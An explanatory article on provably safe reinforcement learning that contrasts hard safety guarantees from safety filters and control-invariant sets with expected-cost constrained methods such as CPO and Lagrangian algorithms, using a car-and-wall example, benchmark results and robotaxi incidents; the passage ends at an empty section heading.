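# Provably safe reinforcement learning: hard guarantees and expected-value safety

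## Why a single failure can matter more than the average

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well things went, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers use the method to train robots, vehicles and game-playing programs. An error in a game may lose the match, but a single error in a physical machine can destroy the equipment or kill someone. An ordinary agent learns what counts as an error largely by making errors. Provably safe reinforcement learning tries to rule out such errors in advance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the name for methods that give hard safety guarantees both while the agent learns and while it does its job.

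### A car and a wall

In this example, a car drives towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance *d* to the wall in metres and its speed *v* in metres per second. Ten times a second, the agent chooses an action, which is an acceleration *a* between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s² (full throttle). Until the car stops, each time step Δt of 0.1 seconds changes the speed to *v* + *a*Δt and the distance to *d* − *v*Δt − ½*a*Δt². The safety specification forbids every state in which *d* is below zero, since the car is then inside the wall. Entering a forbidden state is a violation.

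A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Krasowski and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state and that the transition function stays the same over time. Slopes, gusts and worn brakes will push a real car off the predicted course. The disturbance is the part of the car's behaviour that the model does not predict.

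The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Today it is usually a neural network, which here would take *d* and *v* as inputs and output *a*. One run of the policy earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is their discounted sum. Learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected sum, which is the average over many runs.

Suppose the car should stop close to the wall as quickly as possible, and the agent loses one point for every second it takes. At the start, the network's choices are arbitrary. To improve them, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know, such as full throttle ten metres from the wall. According to Krasowski and colleagues, an ordinary agent explores randomly and carries out undesired actions many times before it learns how to earn the most reward. This learning phase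 is called training, and the later phase, in which the finished policy drives the car, is called deployment. Engineers can do much of the training in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but an agent that trains or refines its skills on the real car can hit a real wall.

### Soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees

The simplest way to make the agent account for the wall is to penalize each crash, say by 100 points. This is a soft constraint, because safety enters the objective but the agent can still try anything. Suppose a cautious policy always stops in time and takes twelve seconds, while a bolder one brakes later, takes eleven, and hits the wall once in 10,000 approaches. Ignoring discounting, the bold policy loses 11 points for time and an average of 0.01 points for crashes, or 11.01 in total, while the cautious one loses 12. A learning algorithm that works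 perfectly will therefore pick the bold policy. The cautious policy scores better only if the penalty exceeds 10,000 points, and against an equally fast policy that crashes once in a million approaches, the penalty would have to exceed a million.

A badly set penalty is only one problem with soft constraints. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written reward may overlook details that the agent then exploits, and that a trained policy may encounter states in deployment unlike any it saw in training. A designer can replace the penalty with a limit on the expected cost of violations, but Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a limit still permits rare catastrophic failures on individual runs. Soft constraints do not need a model of the car, because the agent learns about safety from experience. This is a considerable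 advantage where a violation does no great damage.

A probabilistic guarantee is stronger. It is a proof that the probability of a violation stays below a stated number, based on a probabilistic model of the system that engineers write down or build from data. It suits systems for which nobody can put firm bounds on the measurement errors and disturbances. Some unsafe actions will still occur, and how much that matters depends on how often the car drives. If the bound is one crash in a million approaches, the probability of at least one crash over a million approaches may still be 63%.

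A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs on any run that the stated model and assumptions allow. Oh and colleagues write it as a condition that, under the chosen policy, the system never enters a forbidden state with probability one. The agent still looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the condition, so averages are used to judge performance but not safety. The guarantee depends on prior knowledge of the system, which Krasowski and colleagues require in the form of a conformant model, meaning one whose predictions include everything the real system can do that matters for safety. The method can't be used without such a model, though the model can be much cruder than reality as long as it errs by predicting too many possible behaviors rather than too few.

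Each of these guarantees therefore holds only under the assumptions of its model. At 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a proof that it can stop within 40 metres is correct. On ice the brakes may deliver only 2 m/s². The car then needs 100 metres and hits the wall, although the proof is still valid, because it assumed stronger braking. The guarantee also depends on how safety is defined. Krasowski and colleagues report that practitioners often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else is not a violation.

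Most of the provable methods use a safety filter, a component between policy and system that checks each action and changes it if it is not verified safe. Suppose the car is 41 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy proposes full throttle. A tenth of a second later the car would be 39 metres away at 20.2 m/s and would need 40.8 metres to stop. It would not have crashed yet, but no action could prevent the crash. So the filter brakes instead, and the car stops with a metre to spare. To decide such cases in general, the filter needs a control-invariant set, a set of states in which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. Oh and colleagues prove that, given a perfect filter and a start inside the largest such set, the system stays safe whatever policies the learning algorithm produces, including the arbitrary ones at the start of training.

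### What is different about physical violations

An average is a good guide when you can keep trying after a failure. A casino can ignore a single loss because the next thousand bets will make up for it. A car that has hit the wall at 20 m/s can't try again, and the 9,999 approaches that went well don't help the people in it. The same algorithm can be harmless in a simulator and dangerous on a test track because a simulator can be reset after a crash.

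Learning also makes violations more likely than a comparison with ordinary machine faults, such as a brake hose bursting at random, would suggest. An exploring agent deliberately tries new actions, and in the example the reward favours dangerous ones because the agent saves time by braking later. The best policy lies right beside the forbidden states, so the agent spends more time near them as its policy improves.

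Scale also makes rare failures matter more. Waymo, a robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. At that pace, an event with a probability of one in a million per ride happens about every two weeks. The cars also run common software. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are present from the beginning of a system's life. In a fleet, this means that every car running the same version has the same faults. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into highway construction zones, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Thirteen incidents are few for a fleet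 of that size, but any of the other cars might have made the same error.

### How much testing can show

Testing the car without proofs can be enough to rule out common failures, but ruling out rare ones takes a very large number of trials. Let *p* be the unknown probability of a failure per trial. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, the largest *p* that one cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one for which this expression equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that *p* is close to 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand.

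Aviation engineers have long asked for much lower failure rates. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, used a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They noted that such systems cost so much that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

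Many engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli examined this approach using data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to the required level. But the later faults cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps with systems that receive an input once a day or once a month, but it helps much less with flight controls, which take in ten or more inputs a second, or with a car that makes ten decisions a second.

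A million simulated cars would get through three billion hours in about four months, but they would establish only the failure rate of the car in the simulator. The result therefore depends on a model, just as a proof does, and it still covers only the situations that came up. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate with it.

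Road traffic has a lower safety standard than aviation, but showing that driverless cars meet it would still take a very large amount of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If deaths do occur, measuring their rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 of them, which means 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more frequent, so a few million miles would be enough if the cars had none, but measuring rates like those of human drivers would take tens or even hundreds of millions of miles, depending on the precision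 wanted.

Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before it put its cars on sale. Ten years later, Waymo had covered more than 270 million driverless miles, almost exactly their lower figure for deaths, but largely while carrying passengers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Strictly speaking, the count of miles restarts after each change that could affect safety.

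Testing examines the real car, but only in the situations that happen to occur. A proof covers every situation, including those too rare for any practical amount of testing to reach, but it applies only to a set of equations that represents the car.

### Cruise and Waymo

Regulators also give single events a weight that averages do not explain, as two robotaxi companies have experienced. Their cases are included only to show the consequences a failure can have, not as examples of provably safe reinforcement learning.

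In September 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, published a comparison in which its cars collided less often than human ride-hail drivers. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over to a safe place, so the car set off again and dragged her about six metres, injuring her further. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business. A later California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without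 a human operator. The accident was not the only cause, since the department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, but that accusation arose from the accident.

Waymo's case is cleaner because nobody was hurt. By the company's own count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over the 270 million miles to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. During the same period, Waymo's cars kept driving into closed roadworks. The company paused its freeway rides in May, changed the software and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure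 on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

From 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as quoted by Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars over driving into closed lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

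If human drivers have several times as many injury crashes, the ban may itself lead to deaths by sending passengers back to them. But these averages are weaker evidence about freeways, because they come mostly from city streets. Waymo opened freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025 and paused them the following May, so a record that ends in June 2026 includes only about half a year of them. A fault that appears only at freeway roadworks barely changes the average, however dangerous it is to the people working there. To have the ban lifted, Waymo therefore has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, rather than that their overall crash rate is low.

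## Safety as a limit on expected cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning nonetheless treats safety as an average. Its standard problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent receives both a reward and a cost at every step. In the car example, the cost could be 1 when the car hits the wall and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) describes this as the most widely adopted approach in the field.

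### What the limit permits

Let J(π) be the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy π, and J_C(π) the expected discounted sum of costs. With *d* as the limit, the problem in Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, is:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ *d*, where J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

An engineer can add more costs, each with its own limit. If the system has finitely many states and the engineer knows its model, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. A robot has infinitely many states and often no reliable model, so the agent has to estimate J and J_C by running the policy and averaging the results.

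Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish), and the limit is 0.01 per episode. Without discounting, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes meets the limit exactly, and it will crash about 100 times over 10,000 episodes. Discounting can make the limit much looser. With γ = 0.99, a crash after 500 steps, or 50 seconds, counts for only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.0066, so a car that hit the wall at that point in every episode would satisfy the constraint. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this distortion in their results by reporting undiscounted totals.

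An average also does not show how the cost is spread across episodes. A policy that costs 25 in every episode has the same mean cost as one that costs 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes and nothing in the rest. If the cost counts the steps a warehouse robot spends in a forbidden zone, the robot briefly enters the zone in every episode under the first policy, while under the second it occasionally spends 1,000 steps inside.

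In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) produced a similar result in a simulation of a double pendulum. They trained agents under a limit on average cost and started them from different positions. The agents learned to prioritize the task from some positions and safety from others. The average cost met the limit, but some runs looked like those of an agent with no safety constraint.

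### From penalties to Constrained Policy Optimization

The simplest algorithm uses a fixed penalty, as in the previous section, and ignores the limit. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region was narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot earned reward but incurred very high costs. Raising the penalty to 5 kept costs low, but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

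Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They replace the constrained problem with the search for a policy that maximises J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − *d*), where the multiplier ν is the current price of a unit of cost. After each round of learning, the algorithm updates the price:

ν_{k+1} = max(0, ν_k + α(J_C(π_k) − *d*))

Here α is a small step size. With a limit of 25 and α = 0.05, a policy with a cost of 45 raises the multiplier by 1, and one with a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.5, though never below zero. Ideally the multiplier settles at a value where the best policy just meets the limit.

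The multiplier reacts only to costs that have already occurred. In the circle task, the four-legged robot mostly stayed within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th iteration. Its costs then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 with a simpler robot, which kept the costs within the limit but substantially reduced the reward. The multiplier's update adds up past excesses over the limit. A later variant, PID-Lagrangian, also adjusts the multiplier according to the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, which dampens these swings in cost.

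Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed, works out a new price at every update instead of carrying the old one forward. One update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate from this record how a small change in the network's weights would affect J and J_C.
3. Choose the change that raises the estimated reward most, while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. Closeness here means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies choose their actions, stays below a number δ.
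4. If no such change exists, ignore the reward and choose the change that lowers the cost fastest.
5. Check the result against the recorded data and shrink the change until the estimates satisfy the constraints.

The estimates are reliable only near the current policy, which is why the algorithm has to take small steps. Achiam and colleagues proved how far an update can overshoot the limit in the worst case:

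J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy and then following the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the possible overshoot is about 1,400 times ε. To keep it below 0.01, ε must be below about 0.000007, so the bound gives little assurance for a car that can crash. The bound also applies to the ideal update, whereas the program uses approximations and a finite sample. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin by penalizing the agent for the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

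In their five combinations of robot and task, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or undershot it. This is a good training result, but it does not prove safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit neither CPO nor the standard Lagrangian methods with a safety guarantee during or after training.

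### Violations during training

These agents also learn what is dangerous by incurring costs, so the limit cannot constrain them until violations have occurred. Even an algorithm that met the limit from the first episode would allow many failures over a long training run. With a limit of 0.01 expected crashes per episode, a million episodes may include 10,000 crashes.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four methods exceeded the cost limit during training, tracking them over 500 million simulated steps on each of eight tasks. When a simulated humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, all four methods ended training within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. For one of the three, P3O, the excess averaged over the whole of training was larger than the cost limit itself. P3O also learned fastest on average. On two navigation tasks, all four methods noticeably exceeded the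 cost limit during training.

Many researchers accept this because they train in simulation. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explicitly set aside safe exploration and assume that violations in training do no harm. An expected-cost limit offers little protection when an agent has to learn on the real car.

### Benchmark results

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, the first widely used set of test tasks for these methods. Simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur costs when they enter hazardous areas or touch fragile objects. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it, and also reran OpenAI's original code with a cost limit of 25 per episode. On four navigation tasks, CPO's mean cost was 2 to 3.7 times the limit, while the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, stayed within the limit on all four.

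Ji and colleagues' own implementations did better, but their mean cost still exceeded the limit on 6 of 20 navigation tasks for PPO-Lagrangian and on 12 for CPO. PPO-Lagrangian sometimes met the limit while achieving almost nothing. For example, a car-like robot that had to press buttons incurred 47% of the permitted cost but earned 1% of the reward of an agent without constraints. The methods did much better on tasks with a speed limit, where PPO-Lagrangian cut costs by 98% and lost 45% of the reward. Ji and colleagues write that all the methods met the limits on the speed tasks on average, but their table shows that the humanoid incurred 2.38 times the permitted cost with another Lagrangian method.

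The comparison by Tomilin and colleagues is larger and more recent. They trained seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, repeated each run ten times from different random starts, and tested each final policy on 128 episodes. A policy counted as safe if its mean cost was below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O had the highest reward in eight and was safe in 17. An agent can avoid most violations with little loss of performance. On an easy navigation task, for example, a method called CRPO steered around most hazards and still reached 31 goals in an episode, compared with 33 for an agent that ignored costs.

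*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a new method that satisfied the cost limit in all its speed and navigation tests and matched or exceeded the rewards of competing methods. Such limits apply to the mean cost, however, so a robot can violate its safety specification in every episode and still meet them.

Wagner and colleagues instead asked how many episodes contained no violation. They set the limit to zero, trained eleven methods for 20 million steps on the harder versions of Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives some of their results for a simple robot that has to reach a series of goals.

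| Method | Episodes without a violation | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.1 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

C-TRPO, FOCOPS and CUP are related to CPO. SB-TRPO is Wagner and colleagues' own method, which requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the greatest possible cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. In this task, safer methods achieved less. The reward measures progress towards the goals, so a negative value means that the robot tended to move away from them. Even then, it committed a violation in more than a tenth of its episodes. The methods did better on easier tasks, and several completed every episode safely when a one-legged robot had to respect a speed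 limit. By comparison, Oh and colleagues used a safety filter that blocks unsafe actions and observed no violations on tasks from the same benchmark, even during training.

A limit of zero expresses hard safety. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. Oh and colleagues therefore describe their problem as a limiting case of the CMDP. The gap in the results arises because the algorithms estimate costs from samples, and a rare violation may not appear in the sample. A zero limit also creates a problem for Lagrangian methods. Wagner and colleagues point out that the multiplier can never fall, because no policy has an expected cost below the limit. The multiplier may stay too low for safety or become so high that the agent stops pursuing its task.

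### Stricter constraints

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the plain average. One is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, this is equivalent to limiting the undiscounted expected cost. The two differ when costs accumulate. A chance constraint of 5% would accept the erratic policy from the earlier example, which incurs a cost in 2.5% of episodes, and reject the steady one. According to Wachi and colleagues, problems with chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step.

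Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of episodes. The steady policy's CVaR is still 25. For the erratic policy, half of the worst 5% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the other half have a cost of zero, so its CVaR is 500 and a CVaR limit of 25 would rule it out. Such a limit accounts for how bad failures are, but it still permits them if they are rare enough. When Sootla and colleagues trained agents under a CVaR limit, a significant number of runs exceeded the permitted cost.

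A per-step constraint limits the expected cost at each step separately. It prevents a policy from concentrating all its risk in one step, but it still averages over runs. A limit of 0.01 per step allows an expected total cost of 10 over 1,000 steps. The strict version requires the cost itself to stay within the limit at every step with probability one. If the limit is zero, this is the condition for a hard guarantee.

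An almost-sure constraint applies to the total cost of each run and requires it to stay within a budget with probability one. The steady policy would satisfy a budget of 25 and the erratic one would not. Sootla and colleagues' method, Sauté RL, makes the remaining budget part of the state. The budget *z* starts at *d* and changes at each step according to

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

Without discounting, the agent subtracts each cost from its remaining budget. The remaining budget matters because a robot with 20 units left can take a shortcut that would exceed the budget of a robot in the same place with 1 unit left. In the double-pendulum task, an agent that could not see its remaining budget did worse and left much of it unused.

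Once the budget falls below zero, Sauté RL replaces the normal reward with a penalty. If the penalty is infinite, any nonzero chance of overspending makes the expected penalty infinite. An optimal policy with a finite expected result therefore stays within budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove this, but a computer cannot train a network with an infinite penalty, so they used 200 in the double-pendulum task. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but such runs became more common at 10,000 and 100,000, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

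The almost-sure guarantee therefore holds for the exact optimum of an idealised problem, but not automatically for a trained network. In a pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues tested five networks per algorithm on 100 runs each, and no run exceeded the budget. By the calculation in the previous section, 100 runs of one network without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 3%. On a Safety Gym task, a few runs exceeded the budget. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, a PPO version of Sauté RL kept even the average cost within the limit in only 6 of 24 cases. Sauté RL also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

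The same caution applies to the other constraints. Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal form of SB-TRPO converges to zero cost if the system has finitely many states and a zero-cost policy exists, but the networks in their experiments do not meet those conditions. Wachi and colleagues list algorithms with guarantees during training, but these need further assumptions, such as known linear dynamics for one chance-constraint method. Without such assumptions, engineers have to rely on testing to judge whether a trained network is safe.

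### Would a large enough penalty do?

If the agent values speed too highly, the obvious remedy is to make crashes more expensive. In a deterministic system, this can work with a surprisingly modest penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers agents that receive a penalty *C* at every step, forever, after they enter an unsafe state. Suppose that a wrong action leads to an unsafe state within *H* steps. The agent can then earn at most the highest reward r_max for *H* steps before the penalties begin, whereas a safe agent earns at least the lowest reward r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action is better whenever

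C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

In the car example, the reward per step lies between −0.1 and 0. A car at 20 m/s that can no longer stop in time hits the wall within four seconds, or 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.15 per step is enough, and it adds up to about 15 points over an unlimited future.

Chance makes the required penalty much larger. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a one-off penalty for unsafe states in systems with random transitions, without discounting:

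R̄ = min(R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step, and *D* is the longest expected time, over all starting states and policies, before an episode ends. *C* now stands for controllability. For any two policies, there is a state in which their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and *C* is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. If the penalty is more severe than R̄, the optimal policy has the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state.

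The previous section compared a cautious policy that takes twelve seconds with a bold one that takes eleven and crashes once in 10,000 approaches. If these were the only policies, *D* would be 120 steps and *C* would be 0.0001, and the formula would give a penalty of 120,000 points. A penalty just above 10,000 was enough in that example, but the formula gives a larger one because it has to cover every reward function within the same range. If the bold policy crashed once in a million approaches, the formula would give 12 million points. No single penalty works for every system, because the required size grows without limit as the difference in risk between policies shrinks.

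Calculating *C* also requires knowing the failure probability of every policy in every state, which is usually impossible. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent estimate the penalty from the rewards and values it has seen so far. In a random system, the estimate grows as the agent accidentally enters unsafe states, so it still has to fail in order to learn.

Choosing a very large penalty isn't a good solution either. In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning, and Achiam and colleagues' robot stopped pursuing its task at a penalty of only 5. Even if learning succeeds perfectly, "safe" in *ROSARL* means that the probability of failure is as low as possible, which can still be well above zero.

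### The case for expected-value safety

The strongest practical argument for expected-cost methods is that they require little prior knowledge, since an engineer has to supply only a cost signal and a limit. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses Lagrangian methods as baselines partly because, unlike shields and predictive safety filters, they need neither a model of the system's dynamics nor a separate description of the safe states. For a robot hand handling soft objects, or a machine that nobody can model accurately, a proof of safety may be impossible to obtain.

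Many costs can also balance out over time. A delivery robot can use more battery power today and less tomorrow, and some extra wear on a joint can be acceptable if the yearly total stays low. Wagner and colleagues criticise positive limits for collisions but consider them appropriate for such costs. For battery use, a rule that no run may exceed the average would only make the robot worse at its job. A limit in physical units is easier to justify than a penalty in points, and engineers can adjust it. When Tomilin and colleagues set the limit for PPO-Lagrangian at 15, 25 and 35, the agents adapted to it on all tasks, although tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward far more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

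Finally, zero risk may be impossible. Suppose that gusts of wind follow a bell curve. Very strong gusts are then extremely rare, but at every step there is some chance of one strong enough to push the car into the wall. No policy can guarantee zero violations in this model, and a car that drove for long enough would almost certainly crash. An expected-cost limit still makes sense, because it distinguishes a policy that crashes once in a million approaches from one that crashes once in a hundred. Tomilin and colleagues make a similar point about real traffic, where unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can make perfect safety impossible. To obtain a hard guarantee, an engineer has to assume that no gust exceeds a certain strength.

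## Finding the states from which failure can still be avoided

A filter that only keeps the car out of forbidden states acts too late, even when an engineer can bound the strength of every gust. In the first section's example, full throttle would have put the car in a permitted state from which it could no longer stop in time. Oh and colleagues call such situations "no-win scenarios", and a safety filter has to keep the car out of these too. The examples in this section use the same car with stronger brakes, which slow it by up to 6 m/s².

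### The induction proof

Let Ω be a set of states. It is control-invariant if, in each of its states, at least one action leads back into Ω whatever the disturbance does within its bounds. To be useful for safety, Ω must also contain no forbidden state. The safe action set of a state *s* is then

A_safe(*s*) = {*a* : every state that can follow *s* under *a* lies in Ω}

A system that starts in Ω and takes only safe actions never enters a forbidden state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

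1. At step 0 the system is in Ω, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is in Ω at step *t*. Since Ω is control-invariant, at least one safe action exists. Whichever safe action the system takes, every possible next state lies in Ω, so the system is in Ω at step *t* + 1.

The system is therefore in Ω at every step, and Ω contains no forbidden state. The proof does not depend on the policy or the reward. It covers only the moments when the agent acts, so for a physical system the engineer must also check the motion between them. Krasowski and colleagues, who use the same argument, add that in an episode of fixed length the last state only has to be permitted, because no action follows it.

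Many sets meet both conditions. One consists of all states in which the car stands still in front of the wall, but a filter based on it would never let the car move. The union of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, so there is always a largest one. A filter that uses this largest set blocks only actions that could lead to a no-win state. In practice, the filter often has to use a smaller set. It may then reject safe actions, which is called conservatism, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

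### The safe set of the car

Under full braking the car stops after *v*² / (2 × 6) metres. It stops in time if this is at most *d*, which gives the safe set

*v*² ≤ 12*d*

At 30 metres, the highest safe speed is √360, or about 19 m/s.

Suppose the agent now holds each action for 0.5 seconds. Full braking then changes the speed to *v* − 3 and the distance to *d* − 0.5*v* + 0.75. The two sides of the inequality become

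(*v* − 3)² = *v*² − 6*v* + 9

12(*d* − 0.5*v* + 0.75) = 12*d* − 6*v* + 9

Both sides of the inequality have changed by the same amount, so it still holds, and the set is control-invariant. A car that stops within the half second then stays where it is. Outside the set, even full braking fails, so no larger safe set exists.

The safe action set follows from the same inequality. At *d* = 30 m and *v* = 18 m/s, an acceleration *a* leads to

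*v*′ = 18 + 0.5*a*

*d*′ = 30 − 0.5 × 18 − ½*a* × 0.5² = 21 − 0.125*a*

The next state is safe if *v*′² ≤ 12*d*′:

324 + 18*a* + 0.25*a*² ≤ 252 − 1.5*a*

*a*² + 78*a* + 288 ≤ 0

This condition holds for accelerations between the roots, −74.1 and −3.89 m/s². The brakes cannot deliver more than 6 m/s², so the safe accelerations run from −6 to about −3.89 m/s². The car is still inside its safe set, but it can no longer coast safely, because half a second of coasting would leave it 21 metres from the wall and needing 27 metres to stop.

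### Backward elimination

Few systems have a safe set that can be written as a short formula. For a system with finitely many states, a simple algorithm finds the largest safe set. Its inputs are the forbidden states and, for every state and action, a list of all states that can follow. It starts with all permitted states and repeatedly deletes those where every action could lead outside the remaining set, stopping when there are no more to delete.

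In this example, the car moves along a row of squares. Each turn, it changes its speed by at most one and then moves as many squares as its new speed. The table shows the pass in which the algorithm deletes each state.

| Speed | 0 squares from the wall | 1 square | 2 squares | 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | safe |
| 2 | pass 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
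| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

A car two squares away at speed 3 survives the first pass, because braking takes it to the last square before the wall at speed 2, which is a permitted state. The first pass deletes that state, so the second pass deletes the earlier state too. The third pass changes nothing.

The algorithm outputs the largest control-invariant set and the safe actions in each of its states. It never deletes a state that belongs to a control-invariant set, because such a state always keeps an action that leads back into the set. The result is guaranteed only if the lists of successors are complete. A real car can be anywhere within a square, so the list for that square must include the successors of every point in it. The amount of computation depends on the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables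 give 10,000 states and six give a trillion.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

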